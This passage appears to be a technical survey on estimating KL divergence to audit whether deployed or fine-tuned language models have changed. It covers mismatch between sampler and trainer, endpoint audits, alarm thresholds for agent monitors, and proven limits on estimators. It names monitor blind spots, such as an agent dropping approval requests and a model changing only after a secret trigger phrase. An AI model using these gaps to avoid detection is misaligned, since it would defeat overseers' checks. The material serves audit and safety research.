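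During reinforcement learning, an inference engine usually writes the responses while a separate trainer computes the gradients. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) stresses that the engine and the trainer have different policies even with identical weights, and that the inference engine's policy is the one deployed. A KL computed from the trainer's probabilities therefore describes a slightly different model from the one users get. *Avalon-M1* (2026) narrows the gap by using a single engine and one copy of the weights for both generation and training, but the two processes still use different kernels.

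The gap can also come from old weights. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two causes by having the trainer score each token a second time with the weights that the sampler used:

$$\log p_{\text{now}} - \log q = \underbrace{(\log p_{\text{now}} - \log p_{\text{old}})}_{\text{policy lag}} + \underbrace{(\log p_{\text{old}} - \log q)}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}.$$

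Here $q$ is the sampler's probability, and $p_{\text{now}}$ and $p_{\text{old}}$ are the trainer's probabilities with current and older weights. The numerical discrepancy stayed roughly constant during training, while the lag grew with the updates. The noise floor for training was the KL between two models trained independently with the same settings. After 40 steps of uncorrected training, the KL between the resulting model and normally trained models was 13 times this floor when the sampler used 8-bit weights, and 345 times when the sampler still had the initial weights. In the second case, accuracy on arithmetic puzzles was 0.2% instead of 46.5%.

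Some of their runs collapsed without the KL showing it, because they measured it on text from the outdated sampler. A monitor that reuses a fixed set of old responses could miss a collapse for the same reason, since those responses don't include the contexts that the new model's own outputs create.

### Audits from outside

Customers and outside auditors rarely get a model's full probability distribution over tokens. Chauvin and colleagues queried 710 endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one provider). Of these, 23% returned log-probabilities, and those covered only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

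Their method sends the letter "x", requests one token, and averages each returned token's log-probability over repeated queries. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference between the averages from two periods. To judge whether this difference is too large to be noise, they pool the measurements, split them at random many times, and count how often a random split gives a difference at least as large. This permutation test accounts for the server's noise without a model of it.

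In tests on 290 altered versions of five small models, the method gave altered models a higher score than unaltered ones 91.5% of the time, and it could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. But because the method is so sensitive, an alarm is only weak evidence that the change matters. The method can also miss a change that doesn't affect the first token, such as a provider making responses shorter.

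If an endpoint returns only text, an auditor can run a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of responses could have come from the same distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) introduced this approach for commercial services. Its test, according to *DiFR* (2025), measures how similar two responses are by comparing them position by position. If responses from the same source are more alike than responses from different sources, the distributions differ. In Chauvin and colleagues' benchmark, this test scored 67.0% and cost $146 a year. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* makes text-only checks much cheaper by searching for prompts on which the most likely next tokens are nearly tied, so that a slight change in the model alters the replies.

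None of these tests estimates a KL divergence. An auditor can estimate one from text alone by sorting the replies into categories and comparing their frequencies. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) sent 12 fixed prompts 50 times each to services hosting DeepSeek models and compared the one-token replies with probabilities from DeepSeek's own service.

A KL computed from counts is above zero even when nothing has changed, because observed frequencies never match the true ones exactly. With $c$ categories and $n$ replies, it averages about $(c-1)/(2n)$, which is 0.09 nats for ten categories and 50 replies. Wu and colleagues simulated 20,000 samples with no change for each prompt and subtracted their average KL from the measured value. After this correction, DeepSeek's own service scored −0.0007 nats against itself, and six other providers scored between 0.12 and 0.57. Chance can't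 plausibly explain those differences, but we can't tell from the scores whether a provider used quantised weights, another version of the model or different software.

### Setting an alarm threshold

Setting an alarm threshold requires knowing the full distribution of KL readings when nothing has changed, not just their average. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) describes an alarm for AI agents that uses this distribution. It counts which tools an agent used in its last 200 calls and computes the KL divergence of these frequencies from a reference. To set the threshold, the software simulates 5,000 sets of 200 calls from the reference frequencies and takes the KL value that only 0.5% of the sets exceed. A second alarm tracks transaction outcomes, and the chance that either alarm goes off by mistake is at most 1% per check. Marín and Chaudhary have not yet tested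 the system on real agents.

For large samples, a formula gives the threshold. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) explains that when nothing has changed, $2n$ times the KL follows a chi-squared distribution with $c-1$ degrees of freedom, where $n$ is the number of samples and $c$ is the number of categories. With ten tools, the 0.5% threshold is about 0.059 nats for 200 calls and 0.012 nats for 1,000 calls.

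A fixed threshold ignores this dependence on sample size. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on unchanging census data. One detector raised an alarm when the population stability index, the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, exceeded the usual threshold of 0.2. It raised alarms on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on an average of 1.6 days with 200, and on none with 300. Ba's formula predicts this problem, since it gives an average index of 0.18, just below the threshold, for ten categories and 50 records even when the data don't change.

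Repeated checks add further false alarms. Marín and Chaudhary's correction accounts for having two alarms but not for checking them repeatedly. With a 1% chance of a false alarm per check, daily checks have about a 97% chance of producing at least one in a year. Keeping the chance at 1% for the whole year would mean raising the tool-call threshold from 0.059 to about 0.096 nats, so the alarm would miss more real changes.

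Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints every hour for over four months. A 1% false-alarm rate would have produced about 45 false alarms a day, so they reported a change only if the statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. This left 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed any of them, so the share of false alarms is unknown.

Sequential tests handle repeated checks more efficiently. *SLICE* (2026) uses e-values to detect whether a service secretly sends some queries to a cheaper model. An e-value measures evidence and averages at most 1 when nothing is wrong. An auditor can multiply e-values from successive checks and raise an alarm when the product reaches 100. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 1%, however long monitoring continues.

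All these thresholds are too low if the observations aren't independent. An agent working on one task may call the same tool 20 times in a row, which makes the frequencies vary more than they would in a simulation of independent calls. Repeated measurements of the unchanged system, with its usual tasks and server load, give a safer threshold.

### What categories and averages hide

Merging outputs into categories can lower the KL divergence but never raise it. Wu and colleagues put every reply with a reference probability below 2% into one category, "other". Suppose this category holds 5% of replies. If harmless rare replies fell from 5% to 3% and a new harmful reply rose from zero to 2%, the KL between the categories would still be zero. Similarly, a count of tool calls doesn't show what the agent did with each tool.

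An average over time can hide occasional failures. The provider DigitalOcean had one of the lowest category-level divergences, at 0.125 nats. But when Wu and colleagues generated 20 longer texts with each service and measured how surprising they were under the reference model, DigitalOcean's texts had the most extreme deviations. On a benchmark of computer tasks, its success rate fell from 82.6% on the quarter of tasks with the least exposure to the model's output to 13.6% on the quarter with the most. Intermittent faults could explain this drop, but longer tasks are also harder, and the gap between DigitalOcean and the comparison service didn't grow steadily with exposure.

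Even a behaviour with its own category can disappear without setting off the alarm. Suppose an agent has ten tools and uses 2% of its calls to ask a human for approval. If it stops asking, the KL rises by only 0.02 nats, well below the threshold of 0.059. The share of 200-call windows that raise an alarm would rise from 0.5% to about 5%. Counting approval requests separately works much better, because an unchanged agent has only about a 0.03% chance of making 400 calls without one.

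## What accuracy is provably out of reach for any estimator?

An alarm threshold marks the range of readings to expect from an unchanged model, but it doesn't show how far the true divergence may lie from a reading. That takes a confidence bound. To show that a model has changed, a developer needs a lower bound, which the true KL exceeds with, say, 95% confidence, while showing that it has barely changed requires an upper bound. Both kinds of bound have proven limits, but the limits on upper bounds are much more severe.

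### Showing that a model has moved

Suppose an auditor has the weights of the model that passed the safety tests but gets only text from the deployed service. Let $P$ be the tested model's distribution over responses and $Q$ the service's. The auditor can compute the probability of any response under $P$ but can only sample from $Q$. The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$, becomes large when the service has lost a behaviour that the tested model had.

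McAllester and Stratos (2020) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that $N$ samples aren't enough to certify a KL above $\ln N$. Suppose a procedure uses $P$ and $N \ge 2$ samples from $Q$ to compute a lower bound on the KL, and the bound is valid with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every pair of distributions. Then the bound is at most $\ln N$ with probability at least $1-4\delta$, however large the true KL is.

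The proof mixes a little of $P$ into $Q$:

$$\tilde Q = \Big(1 - \frac1N\Big)\,Q + \frac1N\,P.$$

The mixture $\tilde Q$ gives every response at least $1/N$ of its probability under $P$, so the log-ratio $\ln(P/\tilde Q)$ is at most $\ln N$ for every response, and so is $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\tilde Q)$. A valid procedure run on samples from $\tilde Q$ therefore returns more than $\ln N$ with probability at most $\delta$.

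To sample from $\tilde Q$, we draw from $P$ with probability $1/N$ and from $Q$ otherwise. All $N$ draws come from $Q$ with probability $(1-1/N)^N$, which is at least 1/4, and the sample is then an ordinary sample from $Q$. So if the procedure returned more than $\ln N$ with probability above $4\delta$ on samples from $Q$, it would do so with probability above $\delta$ on samples from $\tilde Q$, which we have just ruled out.

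With 10,000 samples, the highest lower bound on the KL that an auditor can certify is 9.2 nats, and certifying 20 nats would take at least 485 million samples. An auditor can get close to the limit in favourable cases. If the tested model always includes a certain phrase and none of 10,000 replies from the service contain it, the service's rate for the phrase is below 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, so the KL is at least $\ln(10{,}000/3)$, or 8.1 nats.

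The auditor can certify less divergence in the case of the lost refusal. The tested model refuses half the time, and 10,000 replies from the service will usually contain no refusal. The auditor can then certify a forward KL of only about 3.4 nats, although the true value is 6.2 if the service refuses once in a million replies and 13.1 if it refuses once in a trillion. A value of 3.4 nats is more than enough to raise an alarm, but the auditor can't determine how rare refusals have become.

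The theorem also covers estimators that train a neural network to tell the two sets of samples apart. Many of these rely on the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which holds for any bounded function $f$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) \ge \mathbb{E}_{P}[f] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[e^{f}\big].$$

The average of $e^f$ can depend almost entirely on outputs too rare to appear in the sample. If $f$ ranges from 0 to $F$, an unseen output with probability $1/N$ can add $e^F/N$ to that average, so a bound that accounts for this can't exceed $F - \ln(e^F/N) = \ln N$. Belghazi and colleagues claimed in a 2018 paper that a neural estimator called MINE needs only a polynomial number of samples, but McAllester and Stratos traced the claim to a misapplied concentration inequality.

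The ceiling disappears if the developer can read both models' log-probabilities. For example, they can sample $N$ responses from the new model $\pi$, compute k3 for each and replace any value above a preset cap $C$ with $C$. The average of k3 never exceeds the reverse KL, and capping can only lower it. Since the capped values lie between 0 and $C$, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with 95% confidence,

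$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \ge \text{average of the capped values} - C\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2N}}.$$

With a cap of 100 nats and 10,000 responses, the margin is 1.2 nats. If every sampled log-ratio is 60 nats, the developer can certify nearly 58 nats, far above the 9.2 nats that the theorem allows without the log-probabilities.

### Showing that a model has not moved

Access to log-probabilities helps much less with an upper bound. Suppose two models each begin a response with a certain odd phrase once in 100,000 times and are identical after every other opening. After the odd phrase, the new model always writes the same 500-token passage. The reference model gives each token of that passage a probability of $e^{-2}$, or about 13.5%, so the log-ratio of the whole response is 1,000 nats. The true KL is 0.00001 × 1,000, or 0.01 nats.

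A developer samples 10,000 responses from the new model and computes every log-ratio exactly:

| Responses that begin with the odd phrase | Probability of such a batch | k1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 0 |
| One | 9.0% | 0.1 nats |
| Two or more | 0.5% | 0.2 nats or more |

No batch gives an estimate near the true KL of 0.01 nats. In the usual batch, all the log-ratios are zero, so the error bar is also zero. The average of $r$, which helped to expose the lost refusal, is exactly 1 and gives no warning. The true standard deviation of a single k1 value is about 3.2 nats, so the standard error over 10,000 responses is 0.03 nats, three times the KL.

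A KL of 0.01 nats is small, but we can't tell that from the batch. If the passage were a thousand times less likely per token under the reference model, or longer, the KL would be higher and 90% of batches would still give an estimate of zero. If a rule converts an estimate of zero into a finite upper bound $U$, we can choose a passage so improbable under the reference model that the true KL exceeds $U$, and the rule will then be wrong about 90% of the time. So no estimator can provide a finite upper bound that is valid for all pairs of models.

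A known ceiling $L$ on the log-ratio makes an upper bound on the KL possible. If none of $N$ sampled responses has some feature, the probability of that feature is below about $3/N$ at 95% confidence, because $(1-3/N)^N$ is about 0.05. So if all the sampled log-ratios are zero, responses with a positive log-ratio add at most $3L/N$ to the KL. With $L$ = 1,000 and 10,000 responses, this limit is 0.3 nats, and lowering it to 0.01 would take 300,000 responses. Real models rarely agree exactly, but the same limit applies to the contribution from responses whose log-ratios are larger than any in the sample, and it must be added to the ordinary sampling error.

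One way to impose a ceiling is to mix a tiny uniform component, say one part in a million, into each of the reference model's next-token distributions. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, no token's log-ratio can then exceed 25.7 nats. For 500-token responses, $L$ is about 12,900 nats. The allowance is 3.9 nats at 10,000 responses, and reducing it to 0.01 nats takes 3.9 million responses. However, the bound applies to the divergence from the altered reference model, which can be much smaller than the divergence from the original.

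*Complexity of High-Dimensional Identity Testing with Coordinate Conditional Sampling* (2022) likewise shows that a lower bound on the reference probabilities makes KL estimation feasible. It assumes that an algorithm knows the reference distribution and can sample from the other distribution with any chosen part of the output held fixed. If every outcome in a finite set has a reference probability of at least $b$, the work needed to estimate KL to within an error of $\varepsilon$ includes a term proportional to $\ln^2(1/b)/\varepsilon^2$. Lowering $b$ from one in a million to one in a trillion quadruples this term, and the term grows without limit as $b$ approaches zero.

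### What the exact next-token sum can find

The Rao-Blackwellised estimator computes the full next-token KL at each position, so it can detect a rare token that no response contains. Suppose the models differ in how often they choose the odd opening, not in what follows it. A certain first token has a probability of 0.00001 under the new model and a log-ratio of 1,000 nats. k1 is still about zero in 90% of batches. The Rao-Blackwellised estimator gives about 0.01 nats from any single response, because every response passes through the first position.

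The Rao-Blackwellised estimator only measures divergence in contexts that the sampled responses reach. In the original construction, both models give the odd phrase the same probability and diverge only after it. The estimator therefore gives the same value as k1 on every response, and both give zero in nine batches out of ten. It fails even though the KL and the estimators' variances are finite, as Amini and colleagues assume in their analysis.

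A log-ratio as large as 1,000 nats would normally build up over many tokens, so the case that the estimator can't repair is also the more realistic one. Training a model to behave differently only after a secret phrase would produce a pair of models much like this. A developer could see the whole 1,000 nats at once by starting a response with the phrase, but would first have to search for the phrase if they didn't know it.

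### KL from text alone

An auditor who can read neither model's probabilities has to estimate both from counts. Statisticians measure the difficulty of such problems by the minimax risk, which is the mean squared error of the best possible estimator on the pair of distributions that is hardest for it. Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of KL Divergence*, proved that the minimax risk for KL is infinite for any number of samples, even with only two possible outcomes.

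The proof compares two candidates for the reference distribution. In terms of refusals, suppose the new model refuses half the time, and the reference model refuses with probability either $1/(2s)$ or $e^{-s}$, for some large $s$. If $s$ = 100,000, the candidate refusal rates are one in 200,000 and practically zero. Under either candidate, a sample of 1,000 reference responses will contain no refusals at least 99.5% of the time. But the KL is about 5.4 nats under the first candidate and 50,000 under the second, so any estimate from such a sample must be off by more than 20,000 nats for at least one of them. Raising $s$ increases this unavoidable error without limit.

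To get a finite risk, Bu and colleagues assume that no outcome is more than $f$ times as likely under the new model as under the reference. With $k$ possible outcomes, $N$ samples from the new model and $N_{\text{ref}}$ from the reference, the minimax risk is then, up to a constant factor and over a wide range of sample sizes,

$$\left(\frac{k}{N \ln k} + \frac{k f}{N_{\text{ref}} \ln k}\right)^2 + \frac{\ln^2 f}{N} + \frac{f}{N_{\text{ref}}}.$$

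The squared term comes from bias and the others from variance. Reliable estimation needs many more than $k/\ln k$ samples from the new model and many more than $kf/\ln k$ from the reference. The factor of $f$ appears because the outcomes that contribute most to the KL can be very rare in the reference samples.

For a single next-token distribution over GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, with $f$ = 1,000, these thresholds are about 4,600 and 4.6 million samples. For the $10^{113}$ possible continuations of 24 tokens, even the smaller threshold exceeds $10^{110}$ samples.

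Han, Jiao and Weissman (2016), in *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions*, independently proved the same rate and built an estimator that achieves it without knowing $k$ or $f$. The gain over counting outcomes, with a small correction for zero counts, is only logarithmic. The best estimator does about as well with $N$ samples as counting does with $N \ln N$. They also showed that estimating the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities, requires no cap on the ratio.

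The number of outcomes, $k$, still matters when the ratio is capped. *KL Divergence Estimation with Multi-group Attribution* (2022) considers pairs of distributions whose ratio never exceeds $t$, so the KL is at most $\ln t$. No algorithm can reliably tell a KL of zero from one of $\tfrac{1}{10}\ln t$ with on the order of $\sqrt{k}$ samples. The argument uses the birthday paradox. If two distributions are each spread evenly over half of the outcomes, the data look the same whether or not the halves coincide, until outcomes begin to repeat, which takes about $\sqrt{k}$ samples. For the 24-token continuations, $\sqrt{k}$ is more than $10^{56}$.

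Even a yes-or-no test for KL can be impossible. Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright (2017) showed in *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* that no finite number of samples suffices to distinguish identical distributions from distributions whose KL exceeds a given threshold, even if the tester knows one of the two completely. With one distribution known, the same test for total variation distance takes on the order of $\sqrt{k}/\varepsilon^2$ samples, where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest distance that the test must detect.

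A monitor also has to tolerate harmless differences, since two servers never produce exactly the same distribution. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that a sample-based test that accepts pairs with small KL and rejects pairs with large TV needs on the order of $k/\ln k$ samples, again even when one distribution is known. Ignoring constants, tolerating small differences in KL raises the requirement for a million outcomes from about 1,000 samples to about 72,000.

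These are all worst-case results, so a text-only estimate may still be accurate for an ordinary pair of models. An auditor who sorts replies into ten categories also has a small $k$. But the auditor can't guarantee the estimate's accuracy without an assumption about how rare a reply can be under the reference model.

More recent lower bounds specific to KL mostly concern the related task of learning a distribution from samples so that the KL from the true distribution to the learned one is small. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (van der Hoeven and Olkhovskaia, 2025) shows that requiring high confidence increases the achievable error more for KL than for squared TV. With $k$ outcomes, $N$ samples and an error probability of $\delta$, the best achievable squared TV is of order $(k + \ln(1/\delta))/N$. For KL, the confidence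 term is larger by a factor of $\ln k$. This extra factor disappears if every outcome has a probability of at least roughly $\ln(k/\delta)/N$, so very rare outcomes are again the cause.

*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) proves a lower bound on how hard it is to learn a token-by-token model of text, measured in sequence KL, and the bound grows with the length of the sequence. Using one shared model at every position doesn't remove this growth if the true distribution lies outside the set of models being fitted. These results limit how well an auditor could reconstruct a service's distribution from its text, which is only one way to measure a divergence.

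### Total variation distance has a ceiling built in

An unseen set of responses can add any amount to the KL, but it can't add more than its own probability to the TV. Price and colleagues use this to get a guarantee that holds for every pair of models, provided that the developer can read log-probabilities. With $r$ again the reference probability of a sampled response divided by its probability under the new model,

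$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\max(0,\, 1 - r)\big].$$

The estimator samples responses from the new model and averages $\max(0, 1-r)$. Code that logs k3 already computes $r$, so the extra work is trivial. Each term lies between 0 and 1, and by Hoeffding's inequality the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true TV with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of responses is

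$$N = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

An error of 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 3.689/0.0002, or about 18,400 responses, and an error of 0.001 would take 1.84 million. Neither number depends on the vocabulary, the length of the responses or how the models differ.

In the lost-refusal example, the estimator is correct on the same batch that gave a misleading k3 estimate. Every response in that batch has an $r$ of 0.5, so the estimate is 0.5, which is the true TV. In the odd-phrase construction, the true TV is about 0.00001, and the estimate from 18,400 responses will nearly always be zero or about 0.00005. Missing the odd phrase does no harm, because the phrase can add at most 0.00001 to the TV.

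If every term in the sample is exactly zero, far fewer responses are enough. By the same reasoning that gave $3/N$ earlier, 300 zeros show that the TV is below 0.01 at 95% confidence. Numerical noise usually prevents exact zeros, so a developer can't rely on this unless the inference engine is deterministic.

The guarantee applies to the average over prompts as well as to a single prompt. If the developer draws a new prompt at random from the same source for each response, 18,400 responses are enough to estimate the average TV over that source to within 0.01. A separate guarantee for each of 1,000 prompts would take 18.4 million responses, and somewhat more if all 1,000 have to hold at once.

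A precise estimate can still be uninformative. TV over whole responses approaches 1 as small differences in wording accumulate, and it was 0.586 even for the two engines running identical weights. A developer who measures a TV near 1 can be sure that the responses differ but learns nothing about refusals. KL remains useful for comparing models that are far apart because it keeps growing after TV levels off.

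Other bounded distances allow similar guarantees. In *Streaming and Sublinear Approximation of Entropy and Information Distances*, Guha, McGregor and Venkatasubramanian (2006) give an algorithm for settings where it can both sample from the distributions and look up probabilities. It estimates any bounded, symmetric divergence $D$ of a standard family, including the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance, to within a relative error of $\varepsilon$. The number of operations is of order $1/(\varepsilon^2 D)$, so a given relative precision requires more operations as the models get closer. KL doesn't qualify because it is neither bounded nor symmetric.

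### Why the number of queries grows with length

Price and colleagues measure an estimator's work in queries, where one query returns all the next-token probabilities after a chosen beginning of a response. Sampling a response of $n$ tokens takes $n$ queries, and scoring it under both models takes another $2n$. $N$ responses therefore take $3nN$ queries, which is of order $n/\varepsilon^2$. For 18,400 responses of 500 tokens, that is about 28 million queries.

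Could a smarter algorithm save queries by picking beginnings where the models seem likely to differ? Price and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, it can't do better than order $n/\varepsilon^2$. Their proof uses pairs of models that write strings of zeros and ones and hide their differences:

1. The first few bits are random and select one of many blocks, all equally likely.
2. Within a block, both models write the same fixed string of bits, which the algorithm doesn't know. The string takes up most of the response.
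3. At the last bit, the models either both choose at random or always choose opposite values. A hidden coin toss for each block decides which.

The TV distance between the models equals the share of blocks where they give opposite values. To tell whether a block is one of these, the algorithm has to query the position just before the last bit, which requires knowing the whole hidden string. A query along the string reveals only the next bit, and any other query reveals only that the guess was wrong. Each query therefore yields a bounded amount of information, and inspecting one block takes about $n$ queries on average. Estimating the share to within $\varepsilon$ requires inspecting about $1/\varepsilon^2$ blocks, just as estimating a coin's bias takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ tosses, so the total is about $n/\varepsilon^2$ queries.

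Noisy log-probabilities only slightly increase the number of queries needed if the noise is small. If the returned probabilities have a relative standard deviation of $\sigma$, the number of queries is of order $(n + n^2\sigma^2)/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. For 500 tokens and the noisiest of the vLLM conditions described earlier, where $\sigma$ was 0.019, the second term adds 18% to the first. The method relies on repeated queries having independent errors. It scores many responses with few repeats each, and corrects the remaining bias using a smaller number of responses scored with more repeats.

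### The price of seeing only samples

Without log-probabilities, the number of samples an auditor needs depends on whether they can choose how a response begins. If they can, they can repeatedly sample the next token after the same beginning and estimate each token's probability from how often it appears. Let $K$ be the largest number of tokens that can come next at any position. Price and colleagues give an algorithm that needs on the order of $n^2K/\varepsilon^2$ such samples, and they prove that every algorithm needs at least on the order of $nK/\varepsilon^2$, again apart from logarithmic factors. Nobody has yet closed the factor-of-$n$ gap between these two bounds.

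The proof of the lower bound uses models that almost always repeat one uninformative token. With probability $1/n$ at each step, they instead output a single draw from a distribution over $K-1$ items, and the models differ only in that distribution. An algorithm needs about $K/\varepsilon^2$ of these informative draws, and getting each one takes about $n$ samples.

For 500-token responses sampled from the 20 likeliest tokens, $n^2K/\varepsilon^2$ is 10,000 times $n/\varepsilon^2$. The ratio was smaller in a simulation with a known TV of 0.388, where reaching a typical error of 0.05 took about 600 times as many queries without log-probabilities as with them.

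On the real engines, a simple version of the sample-only method underestimated the distance between vLLM and SGLang, giving 0.16 instead of 0.586 even after 250,000 resampled tokens per response. Half the responses contained at least one token with a probability of about 0.0008 or less, and estimating such a probability takes more than 1,000 samples at that position alone.

Many services don't let users supply the beginning of a response, so an auditor can collect only complete responses. In the worst case, the number of responses needed grows exponentially with their length. Even testing whether two distributions over strings of $n$ bits are identical or far apart in total variation distance takes on the order of $2^{n/2}$ samples, which is about $10^{15}$ for 100 bits.

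## If the true divergence is small, how much can behaviour have changed?

Even without the estimation errors described so far, the divergence is a single number that sums up changes across all possible responses, while a safety reviewer wants to know about a particular kind of response, such as refusals or instructions for making a weapon. A small divergence limits how much the rate of such a behaviour can have changed, but a behaviour that started out rare could still have become several thousand times more common.

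### From a divergence to a rate

Take any yes-or-no behaviour on a single prompt. Let $b$ be its base rate, and let $p$ be its rate under the new model. We can apply the chain rule in two stages, first to whether a response shows the behaviour and then to which response it is:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{kl}(p, b) + p\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{with}} + (1-p)\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{without}},$$

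$$\mathrm{kl}(p,b) = p \ln\frac{p}{b} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-b}.$$

$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{with}}$ compares the two models' distributions among responses that show the behaviour, and $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{without}}$ does the same for the rest. Neither can be negative, so $\mathrm{kl}(p,b)$ is at most the full divergence. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, by which summarising the data can't make two distributions easier to tell apart. $\mathrm{kl}(p,b)$ equals the full divergence if training changed only how often the behaviour occurs, as in the lost-refusal example.

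The inequality also holds for the average of any score between 0 and 1, such as a judge model's harmfulness grade (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017, *Fano's inequality for random variables*). To find the highest and lowest possible rates, we set $\mathrm{kl}(p,b)$ equal to the known divergence and solve for $p$. No formula gives the solution, but a computer can find it numerically (*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, 2025).

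Most discussions use Pinsker's inequality instead, which doesn't require the base rate. *KL Before and After Mixing* (2026) proves it in two lines. As a function of $p$, $\mathrm{kl}(p,b)$ is zero at $p=b$, and its second derivative, $1/[p(1-p)]$, is never below 4. Integrating twice gives $\mathrm{kl}(p,b) \ge 2(p-b)^2$, and therefore

$$|p-b| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}.$$

The right-hand side of Pinsker's inequality reaches 1 at 2 nats. No rate can change by more than 1, so the inequality adds no information at 2 nats or above.

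The Bretagnolle–Huber bound never quite runs out. Its proof compares two limits on the quantity $\sqrt{pb}+\sqrt{(1-p)(1-b)}$. This is the average of $e^{-\ell/2}$, where $\ell$ is the log-ratio of the two-outcome distributions, so Jensen's inequality makes it at least $e^{-\mathrm{KL}/2}$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality makes it at most $\sqrt{1-(p-b)^2}$. Combining the two gives

$$|p-b| \le \sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

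According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's inequality is the tighter of the two up to 1.594 nats, and Bretagnolle–Huber is tighter above that.

Here are both bounds at some of the sequence KL values met earlier, along with the exact limit for a behaviour with a base rate of one in a million:

| Source of the KL value | Sequence KL | Largest change, Pinsker | Largest change, Bretagnolle–Huber | Highest rate, from one in a million |
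|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two engines with the same weights, 500 tokens | 0.65 nats | 57 points | 69 points | 6.4% |
| Latif and colleagues' GRPO run, at most | 1.5 nats | 87 points | 88 points | 14% |
| GPT-2 tuned for positive film reviews | 6.7 nats | no limit | 99.94 points | 53% |
| Ziegler and colleagues' target for 24 tokens | 8 nats | no limit | 99.98 points | 63% |

The value for the GRPO run is the highest logged per-token KL, 0.0019 nats, multiplied by the average response length, which was at most about 790 tokens.

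At 6.7 or 8 nats, neither general bound rules out any change that a reviewer would worry about. A sharper inequality wouldn't help much with common behaviours, because these changes are possible. A behaviour with original probability $b$ can become certain with a divergence of only $\ln(1/b)$ nats, so 6.7 nats is enough to take one from 0.12% to 100%.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) prove in *THINKSAFE* that restricting a model to a fraction $\alpha$ of its responses requires a KL divergence of at least $-\ln\alpha$ nats. This minimum equals the divergence produced by the lost refusal. If 5% of responses to a prompt are unsafe, eliminating them can therefore take as little as 0.05 nats, and so can eliminating refusals that make up 5% of responses. A low divergence is equally compatible with an improvement and a deterioration of that size.

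### When the behaviour starts out rare

Suppose a reference model does something dangerous once in a million responses to a prompt, and the new model's divergence from it on that prompt is 0.1 nats, less than a sixth of the 0.65 nats that a change of serving software produced. Setting $\mathrm{kl}(p, 0.000001) = 0.1$ gives $p = 0.012$, so the behaviour can become about 12,000 times as common.

Pinsker's inequality would allow a change of up to 0.22, which is far too loose. Gerchinovitz and colleagues give two closed-form bounds that take the base rate into account:

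$$p \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}+\ln 2}{\ln(1/b)}, \qquad p \le b + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\max\{\ln(1/b),\,2\}}}.$$

Here the two bounds give 0.057 and 0.085, both tighter than Pinsker's bound but still several times the exact limit. At 8 nats, the first bound is almost exact.

For a behaviour that is still uncommon after training, $\mathrm{kl}(p,b)$ is roughly $p\,[\ln(p/b) - 1]$. The 12,000-fold increase requires little divergence because it enters only through its logarithm, 9.4, which is then multiplied by the new rate of 0.012. If the base rate were one in a trillion instead of one in a million, reaching the same 1.2% would require 0.27 nats instead of 0.10.

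If we sample 300 responses from this new model and look for the behaviour, we have a 97% chance of seeing it at least once. With an unchanged model the chance would be only 0.03%, so a single genuine sighting is strong evidence of a change. If we compute k1 from the same responses, we get about 0.10 ± 0.06 nats. That estimate is roughly correct, but nobody would find it alarming, and we can't tell from it that the whole divergence comes from one dangerous behaviour. In a real model, ordinary changes in wording would add to both the estimate and its noise.

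Direct observation requires the developer to know which behaviour to look for and to have a classifier that detects it with few errors. A classifier that mistakenly flags 1% of harmless responses would flag about three in 300 even if the model hadn't changed.

Measuring the forward KL as well would help with some changes but not others. These are the exact limits when either divergence is 0.1 nats:

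| Change | Reverse KL of 0.1 nats | Forward KL of 0.1 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Rise from one in a million | up to 1.2% | up to 9.5% |
| Fall from 1% | down to zero | down to one in 6 million |
| Fall from 50% | down to 28% | down to 29% |

The forward KL prevents an existing behaviour from disappearing completely, but a behaviour that falls from 1% to one in 6 million has practically disappeared.

### Averages over prompts

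Developers usually know at most the average divergence over a set of prompts. Latif and colleagues derive a limit on behaviour change from this average in an appendix on what KL regularisation can and can't establish. They apply Pinsker's inequality to each prompt and then average. Because the square root is concave, the average rate of a behaviour can change by at most $\sqrt{\bar K/2}$, where $\bar K$ is the average KL. Gerchinovitz and colleagues show that the sharper limit also holds for averages, with $\mathrm{kl}(\bar p, \bar b) \le \bar K$ for the average rates $\bar p$ and $\bar b$.

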